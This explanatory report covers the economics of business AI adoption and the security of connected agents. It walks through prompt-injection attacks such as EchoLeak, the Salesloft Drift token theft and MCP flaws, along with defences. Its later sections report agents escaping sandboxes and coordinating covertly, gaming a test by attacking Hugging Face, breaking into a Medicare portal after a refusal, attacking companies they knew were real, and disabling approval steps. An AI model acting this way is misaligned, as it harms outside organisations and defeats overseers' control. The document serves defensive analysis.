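Official American figures suggest that AI use is less common. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), compared with an American figure of 78% in the executive survey. Part of the gap comes from counting every business equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use at 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The executive survey also counted any current use of AI, while the Census asks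 about use in a business function.

The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, but in November 2025 it broadened the question to include any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the apparent jump in adoption at that point is therefore due to the new wording. On the old question, adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). This growth means many companies had used AI for less than a year when they answered questions about its results.

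### The bottleneck formula

Arithmetic explains part of the gap between tasks and companies. Suppose a loan takes ten hours of a bank's staff time. Drafting the credit memo takes four of them, and the other six go on getting documents from the borrower, checking the draft and agreeing terms. If AI speeds up only the drafting, the bank's total output rises by this factor:

gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

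- *s* is the share of the process that AI speeds up, here 0.4.
- *k* is how many times faster that part becomes.

If AI drafts twice as fast, output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 1.25. If drafting becomes instantaneous, s/k falls to zero and the factor is 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, which is the most the bank can achieve by improving drafting alone. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster component can speed up a whole machine.

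| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The table also shows that, under the formula, better models can still help by speeding up a larger share of the work. Doubling the speed of 80% of the work brings the same gain as making 40% of it instantaneous. A model that drafts faster would help the bank little, but one that could also collect the borrower's documents and resolve discrepancies would help a lot. Reorganising the work can increase s too, for example if the bank drops a check that duplicates another one.

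### Review queues

Hours saved on drafting often can't go to the remaining steps, although the formula assumes they do. An analyst may have no authority to approve a memo, for example, so the extra drafts wait for the credit officer.

Suppose the officer can check 30 memos a week and the analysts write 24. With AI, the analysts write 40, 1.67 times as many. The bank completes at most 30 loans, or 1.25 times as many as before, and the backlog grows by ten memos a week. If the officer needs longer to check an AI draft because its mistakes are harder to spot, the bank might complete fewer loans than it did without AI.

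Delays grow well before the officer runs out of time. If memos arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to check, a standard approximation is:

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the officer's time spent on reviews. At 80%, a memo waits four times as long as an average review takes, and at 95%, 19 times as long. A modest increase in drafts can therefore make borrowers wait much longer.

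There is little good evidence on how much time companies spend on such checks. At the software company described earlier, each reviewer had twice as many code changes to check. Workday, which sells business software, claims that reviewing and correcting AI output takes up 37% to 40% of the time AI saves, according to The Next Web. If so, about 37 minutes of each hour saved would remain after checking.

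### Time saved and money earned

As with the hospital's notes software, saved time raises profit only if it cuts costs or brings in more business. So far there is little sign of savings on staff. Two thirds of McKinsey's respondents said AI had caused little or no change in total employment. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 executives, found little evidence that AI would soon reduce total employment.

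Companies that reorganise to get more out of AI often look worse at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people has sales of £10 million, or £100,000 per person. It assigns five people to clean up its data and rewrite its procedures, and sales fall to £9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The five people have made something valuable, but the accounts record most of their work as an ordinary cost. Two years later, the new procedures help the firm sell £11 million with the same staff, and measured productivity is 10% above where it started.

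Economists call this dip and rise the *productivity J-curve*, after its shape on a chart. Measured productivity is too low during the reorganisation because it doesn't count the new procedures as output. It is too high afterwards because it counts the benefits but not the procedures that helped produce them. Factory electrification took decades to produce gains for similar reasons. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, apply that history to AI and note that companies make large investments of this kind before productivity data can confirm the return.

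A reorganisation that will pay off looks the same in its first year as one that won't, so a supplier could use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result. The explanation is useful only with a deadline, such as a date by which the firm in the example should pass £100,000 per employee.

### Telling the explanations apart

Integration, the models, competition or time could each explain low profit, so low profit alone can't show which is responsible. But each would produce different results in other data.

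| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poor integration | The same model does better after a company connects its data or changes the process | Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's high performers redesigned workflows, against a quarter of the others |
| Unreliable models | A better model in the same process reduces corrections and review time | S&P Global found that confidence in accuracy was a leading obstacle |
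| Gains passed to customers | Prices fall and sales volumes rise while margins stay flat | Few executives report higher sales per employee |
| Too little time | With the same model, early adopters do better than recent ones | Executives expect larger effects within three years |

McKinsey's result on redesigned workflows is weaker support for integration than it appears, because the same person reported both the redesign and the profit. Someone who believes AI transformed the company is likely to report both. Profitable companies can also more easily afford a reorganisation.

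Competition could make a very useful technology look unprofitable. Suppose a law firm charges £1,100 for a contract that costs it £1,000 to produce, and AI cuts that cost to £800. If rivals use the same tools and the price falls to £900, the firm still makes £100 and the client saves £200. In the theoretical study *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) argues that AI agents will squeeze middlemen such as consultancies and insurers in this way by making it easier for customers to search and switch.

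The executive survey counts against this as the main explanation so far. It covered sales volume, so it should have detected companies that sold more at lower prices. But it would miss better quality, or cheaper work that customers didn't buy more of.

A company could separate the first two explanations with the four-group test described earlier, if it also recorded review hours and the errors staff corrected. To check the other two, it would need the prices it charged and a record of how results changed over time with the same model and procedures. Asking executives whether AI "contributed to profit" can't distinguish the four explanations, even in a large survey.

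### Better models as a cure for bottlenecks

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a mathematical model of how people and AI systems form firms to challenge the assumption that organisational bottlenecks will remain as models improve. People who say that integration limits the value of AI often make that assumption. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, and they stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

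They distinguish *competence*, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from *coordination*, which is the ability to work well with others. In their main example, a firm's competence depends on its average coding skill and its average writing skill:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The bottleneck formula applies here too, with each skill responsible for half of the work. A worker with 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8. Raising coding tenfold, to 90, lifts competence only to 1.98, while raising writing from 1 to 2, with coding still at 9, lifts it to 3.27. A model can therefore improve enormously where it is already strong and barely help a company, then help a great deal after a small improvement where it is weak.

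Coordination sets how large a firm can usefully grow. Larger firms can divide the work more finely, but people lose information when they hand work over and spend more time keeping track of one another. With c for average coordination, output per worker is highest at this size:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

At a coordination of 0.75, the figure for the example's coders and writers, the best size is six workers. At 0.9 it is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because each added worker makes the others more productive. So capability can improve smoothly while its economic effect stays small for a long time and then suddenly becomes very large. Imas and colleagues think this helps explain why rapid progress has changed the economy so little up to now. Current models do well on many tasks but still coordinate poorly.

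Their evidence for poor coordination is reasonable but incomplete. They cite tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and a September 2026 interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. Nobody has measured a real model's coordination on the formula's scale, so we can't tell how far away the threshold is.

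Company profits would be a poor sign that a huge improvement in AI was coming. Imas and colleagues assume that competition keeps firms from earning more than their costs, so the benefits of even a huge improvement would mostly go to customers through lower prices. In one of their examples, firms made up only of AI agents become cheaper than firms of people when the agents' coordination passes about 0.85, and the number of human specialists at work drops from twelve to none. New competitors without the human firms' bottlenecks replace them, and the human firms do not recover by integrating AI.

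A firm in this model can rent the AI and put it to work immediately, whereas a real bank first has to connect it to the accounts, decide which customers' records it may open and satisfy a regulator. An AI with better coordination could take over handing work between teams, chasing missing documents and noticing when two departments have different figures. It would still need permission to see the records, even at a new bank run by AI agents.

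## How outsiders can attack a connected model

A bank that gives an AI system permission to read its loan records also gives outsiders a reason to attack that system. An attacker can plant text that changes what the model does, or steal the surrounding software's access to the records. A more capable model might be harder to mislead with planted text, but it would not protect against stolen access, which an attacker can use without going through the model.

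### Instructions hidden in ordinary documents

To prepare a credit memo, the harness joins the analyst's request, the bank's instructions and the manufacturer's documents into one sequence of tokens. Someone at the manufacturer could add a line to its accounts telling any AI system to describe the company's cash flow as strong. The model may then report that line as part of the accounts or obey it, because nothing in the sequence reliably shows whose instructions it should follow.

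In *prompt injection*, text that a model reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form field meant for something harmless, such as a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command separately from the surname, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that software also can't check ordinary language as strictly as a date field, because ordinary language has no fixed format.

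The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, whereas in *jailbreaking* the user tries to get forbidden output from a model. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as a potential embarrassment for the model's supplier, although an attacker could use it to take the developers' own data.

This weakness exists partly because current models aren't capable enough. If a future model could tell the analyst's instructions from the borrower's text as reliably as a database separates commands from data, connecting it to outside documents would be much less risky. Until then, the bank has to compensate through the way it connects the model.

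### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things. The credit memo agent could have all of them:

- *Access to private data.* The agent can read the accounts of the bank's borrowers.
- *Exposure to untrusted content.* It reads documents that the manufacturer sends.
- *A way to send data out.* It can email the manufacturer to ask for a missing document.

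An outsider can steal data through an agent that reads text outsiders can write, has access to private data, and can send messages. An instruction planted in that text could tell the agent to look up a competitor's accounts and include them in its next email. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

The bank has a good reason to give the agent each of the three things an attacker needs. The agent can't write a memo without the bank's records and the borrower's documents. The integration that adds the most value is often the one that supplies the third. In the earlier loan example, drafting took only four of the ten hours, so the bank gains much more if the agent also collects missing documents, but this gives the agent a way to send data out.

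It is also easy to overlook the ways data can leave. Willison points out that a tool that fetches a web page, loads an image or shows the user a link can send data to an attacker. He thinks the Model Context Protocol (MCP) increases the risk by encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. A bank could approve a records connector in March and an email connector in June, find nothing wrong with either, and end up with all three conditions. One MCP server for GitHub met all three by itself because it could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

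The three conditions cover only theft. The planted line about cash flow works even if the model can't send data out, because the harm occurs when the bank approves a bad loan. To prevent that, the bank would have to take the figures from a source the borrower can't edit, or have the credit officer check them against such a source.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak confidential details from those files by sending the employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email, the instructions could make Copilot include the details in its answer in a form that sent them to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

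Microsoft had a filter for hostile instructions, another for outgoing links, and a list of sites that the program could contact. Aim Labs found a route through gaps in all three. Reddy and Gujral report that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with nothing for customers to install, and that both made it public on 11 June.

Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation in its assessment three days after publication, according to the official record reproduced by the vulnerability register GCVE (2025). EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that injection could work against a widely used office product, but not that a company has lost data this way.

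Microsoft gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the American National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to GCVE's copy, Microsoft assumed that an attacker could reach beyond Copilot into other systems and alter some data, while the database's score includes neither assumption. The two organisations disagree about where a connected assistant ends and the systems around it begin, which matters to any company estimating the damage such a flaw could do.

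Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which somebody used prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in live use. That seems too strong. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. His longer essay lists examples going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. The main difference was that the victim didn't have to click.

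Suppliers promptly fixed almost all of the flaws on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route through which an attacker could extract data. Such a fix protects customers of that product but leaves the model just as likely to follow planted instructions. It also doesn't help a company that connects its own tools, because the supplier can't block a route it doesn't know about.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

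Drift, sold by the software firm Salesloft, is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. This kind of connection uses an *OAuth token*, a string of characters that one program sends to another in place of a password. Anyone who steals the token gets whatever access it gives.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems.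 The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attacker didn't have to deceive Drift's model, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. That September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed account of its losses. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Some customers had pasted passwords or access tokens into those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had cancelled the stolen Drift tokens.

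Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage service. A breach of a chatbot could therefore spread to systems the chatbot had never connected to. The attacker also used tokens for another Drift product to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The security company Sophos (2025) also used Drift, but without a direct connection to Salesforce, and said this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Sophos was assessing itself, and the investigation was still going on. But its claim fits how the attack worked, because without that connection there was no token for attackers to use to get into Salesforce through Drift.

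The breach is evidence about the risks of integration, not about language models, because any web software that stores its customers' tokens could fail in this way. One supplier's poor security exposed hundreds of organisations, most of which could not have improved it. Partner programmes could concentrate this risk further. An integrator that holds working tokens for a hundred banks is a more attractive target than any one of those banks, and staff certification in Claude or ChatGPT doesn't show that the integrator stores the tokens safely.

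### Flaws in MCP servers and libraries

The developers of each MCP server have to write most of the safety checks themselves, and they often make the same mistakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had all corrected the same type of error. Their servers accepted an address from an agent and contacted it without properly checking where it led. A server often sits inside an organisation's network, so an outsider who can steer the agent, for example through prompt injection, may be able to reach internal systems.

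Google's flaw has a severity of 8.0 out of 10. In JPMorgan's server, one tool checked addresses against an approved list, but another fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that didn't have the problem.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five flaws, predicted in May that teams that shared no code would repeat the error, and he now considers the prediction confirmed. Five cases in such different organisations are reasonable evidence that the mistake is easy to make. To know how common it is, we would need the number of servers he examined without finding it. Google's public advisory credits him, but most of the details about the other four flaws come from his own account. He also says that five American federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

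Anthropic itself made mistakes in a server meant to show other developers how to connect models safely to Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* describes three flaws that together let an attacker read, delete or overwrite files. An attacker could trigger them through content the assistant read, such as a project's description page. The security firm Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025, and Anthropic released fixes in December. Each flaw alone would have been much less useful to an attacker, so a company that reviews tools one at a time can miss the danger.

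A third case involves the official MCP library for Python. When a program needed to log in, it got the location of the login service from the server it was connecting to, and didn't always check that location. A malicious server could use this to obtain the program's credentials for a real service, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). The security firm Cycode demonstrated the whole exchange in a test. The maintainers had released corrected versions by September 2026, but the update has no effect on two of the login methods until the developer also specifies which login service to expect.

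That exception shows how much protection depends on the people who install the software. Nik Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that a major revision of MCP in July 2026 increased this dependence. Kale says the revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers. Some of that is unavoidable, since a general standard can't list the addresses that each bank allows. But it adds to the work of integration, and a mistake in that work can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

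### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, and can add filters that look for hostile text before the model reads it. Both reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch, say, 95% of attacks, because in the security of web applications that is a failing grade. An attacker can usually try again, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

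chance = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Here r is the success rate of a single attempt and n is the number of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |

A tenfold better filter helps a great deal against an attacker who sends a few emails, but much less against one who sends hundreds. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the danger from a careless attacker who sends a hundred copies of one email, because the copies would mostly fail together. It understates the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure. Researchers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to the particular defence.

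A developer's reported success rate for prompt injection means little without the test conditions. A buyer needs to know how many attempts each attacker had, whether attackers could adapt to the defence, and which tools and filters were switched on. The same model could have a 1% rate when a chatbot faces a single fixed attack and a much higher rate when persistent attackers target an agent that can browse the web.

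Reddy and Gujral suggest that software should mark text from outside the organisation and instruct the model not to follow any instructions inside the marks. This works only if the model follows that instruction every time, so the boundary between trusted and untrusted content is weaker than the hard one they present. They also describe a firmer version that keeps outside emails away from internal documents altogether, but its answers may leave out something relevant.

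### Limits on access and human approval

*Least privilege* means giving each connection only the access its job requires. This limits what an attacker can reach through a successful injection, though it doesn't make one less likely. For the credit memo, the bank could let the agent read only the manufacturer's records and send email only to the manufacturer's registered address. An attacker who planted an instruction could then steal little except the manufacturer's own data. The bank would still need to keep its internal notes out of the agent's reach, since a borrower could use them to learn the lowest interest rate the bank would accept.

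An agent limited to one borrower's data can't compare the manufacturer with similar companies, which a good memo might do. The bank could have separate software calculate industry averages and give the agent only those, but this would take more integration work.

Companies can also limit how long access lasts. After the Drift breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of its outside integrations every week. It recommends restricting which internet addresses can connect, so that a stolen token is useless elsewhere. These measures would have helped against the Drift attacker, who used the tokens from computers unrelated to Drift.

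Human approval limits damage only if the person can see what they are approving. In the Python library flaw, for example, one login method required a person to approve a sign-in, but according to Cycode the page they saw was the real one. The severity score was 6.5 for that method and 7.5 for the methods that involved no person, so the maintainers gave the approval step only a little credit.

A dispute in April 2026 was about the same question. The security company OX Security claimed that the way MCP starts certain tool servers let attackers run commands on other companies' machines, and said its researchers had done so on six commercial services. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reply that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly permit the change. That argument is reasonable for a program on the user's own computer,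 but much less convincing for a service that accepts settings from strangers, where the person giving permission may be the attacker. Anthropic later advised developers to use this part of MCP with caution.

Approval also takes time. A credit officer who already has more memos than she can check won't closely read 15 tool-call requests for each memo. The bank would do better to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a document outside the bank or changing a loan, and to show her the exact content and recipient.

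### Separating instructions from data

The firmest protection comes from designs in which outside text can't choose the agent's actions. CaMeL, which researchers proposed in 2025, is the best known. Applied to the credit memo, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A model turns the analyst's request into a plan, written as a short program, before it sees any outside document.
2. Ordinary software carries out the plan. When it reaches a document, a second model extracts the item that the plan asks for, such as the yearly cash flow. The second model has no tools.
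3. The software keeps a record of where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against the bank's rules. One rule might be that another borrower's data may never go into an email to the manufacturer.

An instruction hidden in the accounts reaches only the second model, which can't send anything or add a step to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which systems a program can use. A sandbox that allows email also allows an email containing stolen data, but CaMeL can block that email based on where its contents came from. CaMeL doesn't need access to a model's internal workings, so a bank could use it with a model it can't inspect.

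The guarantee does not rule out the hidden line making the second model report a false cash flow, which would then go into the memo. It also depends on somebody at the bank writing the right rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that some of Python's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. A language designed for the purpose would allow stronger proofs.

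CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. If an agent with a fixed plan finds an unfamiliar subsidiary in the accounts, it can't decide to look it up, as an ordinary agent could, unless the plan already allowed for it. The design therefore suits routine work with predictable steps better than investigation, although a more capable model would add the most to investigation. Willison also notes that approaches application developers have to build in don't protect people who combine tools themselves.

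These defences would have had very different effects in the two cases from 2025:

| Defence | EchoLeak | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Microsoft's filter missed the email, though a better one might have caught it | No effect, since the attacker didn't need to mislead a model |
| Least privilege | Keeping outside email out of Copilot's searches would have closed this route | Narrower tokens would have exposed less, and companies without a connection had no token to lose |
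| Human approval | Could have helped only if Copilot had asked before its answer contacted an outside site | No effect, since the tokens worked without a person |
| Separating instructions from data | Should have blocked the leak if the rules covered links and images in answers | No effect, since the attacker bypassed the chatbot |

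## When connected agents exceed their permission, and who is responsible

An agent can also do damage without an outside attacker. If it can't finish a task with the access it has, it may find a way to get more. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems in this way. Most of these agents were in training or under test, with weaker safeguards than customers get, so the cases are poor evidence of how often a bank's own agent would misbehave. They are better evidence of how an agent goes wrong, how slowly people notice, and how two organisations can each assume the other has closed a gap.

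### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software packages through a service inside OpenAI. The agents found security flaws in that service. They used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

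About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

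The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR found that the agents involved had usually received a task they could not solve legitimately. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they got the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

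OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this activity was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

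OpenAI's customers get protections that this test left out. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both figures come from OpenAI, which improved the monitoring with hindsight of this incident. METR's team didn't check them because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). If accurate, a hundredfold reduction would still be a strong reason not to apply the test results directly to customers.

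METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that when drafting the report it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

### An agent that was researching medical spending

In OpenAI's other serious case, an internal agent was doing routine research on medical spending in Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the events through emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

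The agent also read parts of the portal's internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or taken credentials. The harm seems to have been small, but the agent had broken into one government website after a refusal at another, without being instructed to.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, 84 days after the break-in, which they had not detected themselves.

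This case is more relevant to a bank than the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Suppose the bank's credit memo agent needs a manufacturer's latest accounts and a company registry refuses its request. The agent might try another employee's login it found in a shared folder. The OpenAI agent lacked the usual safeguards, so a customer's agent should be less likely to do this. The bank can also instruct its agent to stop and ask a person after a refusal, and it can limit which websites the agent's software can contact.

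### Tests that reached real companies

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic's instructions stated that the environment had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

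The three models behaved differently when they found signs that a target was real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* took credentials from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and it continued anyway.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was simulated.
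- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. That reasonably explains how the runs began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had recognised the company as real.

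Anthropic began its review on 23 July and told the organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools but, as OpenAI notes in its account of the incident, hadn't explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use it.

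Willison finds the result "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled safeguards. His explanation is fair but only partly reassuring. Customers normally keep the safeguards, but a bank could easily give an agent web access for one purpose and forget to rule out others.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler seems right that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic's six runs come to about one in 23,500, but a bank can't use this as the failure rate for its own agent. The bank's agent would have safeguards and no instruction to attack, which should make such behaviour rarer. But it would also have real records and working logins from the start, so a mistake could do harm without a break-in.

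### Whether a more capable model makes the same connection riskier

AISI also tested OpenAI's models in a simulation that used no live systems. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The filters that normally block such attacks were off. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

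Astra often asked for permission before an attack and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A bank that automatically approves its agent's requests would create much the same situation.

The main weakness of the result is that the model may have behaved differently because it found signs of a simulation. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% also combines two changes, since a model can complete more attacks by attempting them more often or by succeeding more often. The risk from a connection depends on both:

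expected harm per task = a × s × h

- *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something it isn't allowed to do.
- *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- *h* is the average harm when it does.

Newer models seem to try to exceed their permissions less often in ordinary work. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic workplace tests, and more resistant to prompt injection. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one set of 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra had 34 serious violations and Sol had 73. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one case it took a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it turned off the approval step for each action.

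AISI also measured how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests, and the rates show no clear rise. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%, The Decoder reports.

Newer models succeed at hacking tests much more often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easiest group in one set of hacking challenges rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest test so far, a simulated company network with strong defences. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

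That network was easier to attack than a well-run bank's in some respects. It had no security staff watching for intruders, some Windows protections were off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models were also told to break in, so the test measured what they can get past rather than whether they would try without being told to.

Roughly combined, these figures suggest that the risk could rise even as behaviour improves. Socket's numbers imply that Astra makes 0.47 times as many serious attempts as Sol, and Irregular's imply that an attempt is 4.5 times as likely to succeed. If both applied to the same tasks, and the harm per success stayed the same, the risk would be about twice as high (0.47 × 4.5 = 2.1). The figures come from very different tests, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. The higher success rate also makes no difference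 where nothing blocks the agent, such as when an agent that already has permission to delete loan records deletes the wrong ones.

Whether capability is levelling off therefore matters for safety as well as for value. If it stopped rising, a bank could rely on each test of its controls for longer. While it keeps rising, a restriction that contained Sol may not contain Astra. But a plateau wouldn't make a careless connection safe, because Claude has already got into real companies using only weak passwords and other basic techniques.

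### Who sets the limits and who can stop the agent

Four parties may have a part in the bank's credit memo agent. A developer makes the model, a software firm builds a lending product on it, an integrator connects the product to the bank's systems, and the bank uses the result. One company can fill several of these roles. A sensible division of the work would look like this:

| | Permissions | Logs | Stopping the agent | Reporting |
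|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trains the model to refuse some actions and filters others | Requests to the model | Can cut off access to the model | Tells customers about dangerous behaviour it finds |
| Product builder | Chooses the available tools and the actions that need approval | Tool calls and approvals | Can switch off a tool for all customers | Tells customers about faults in the product |
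| Integrator | Sets up each connector's login | Changes to the connections | Only while it still has access | Tells the bank about mistakes in the set-up |
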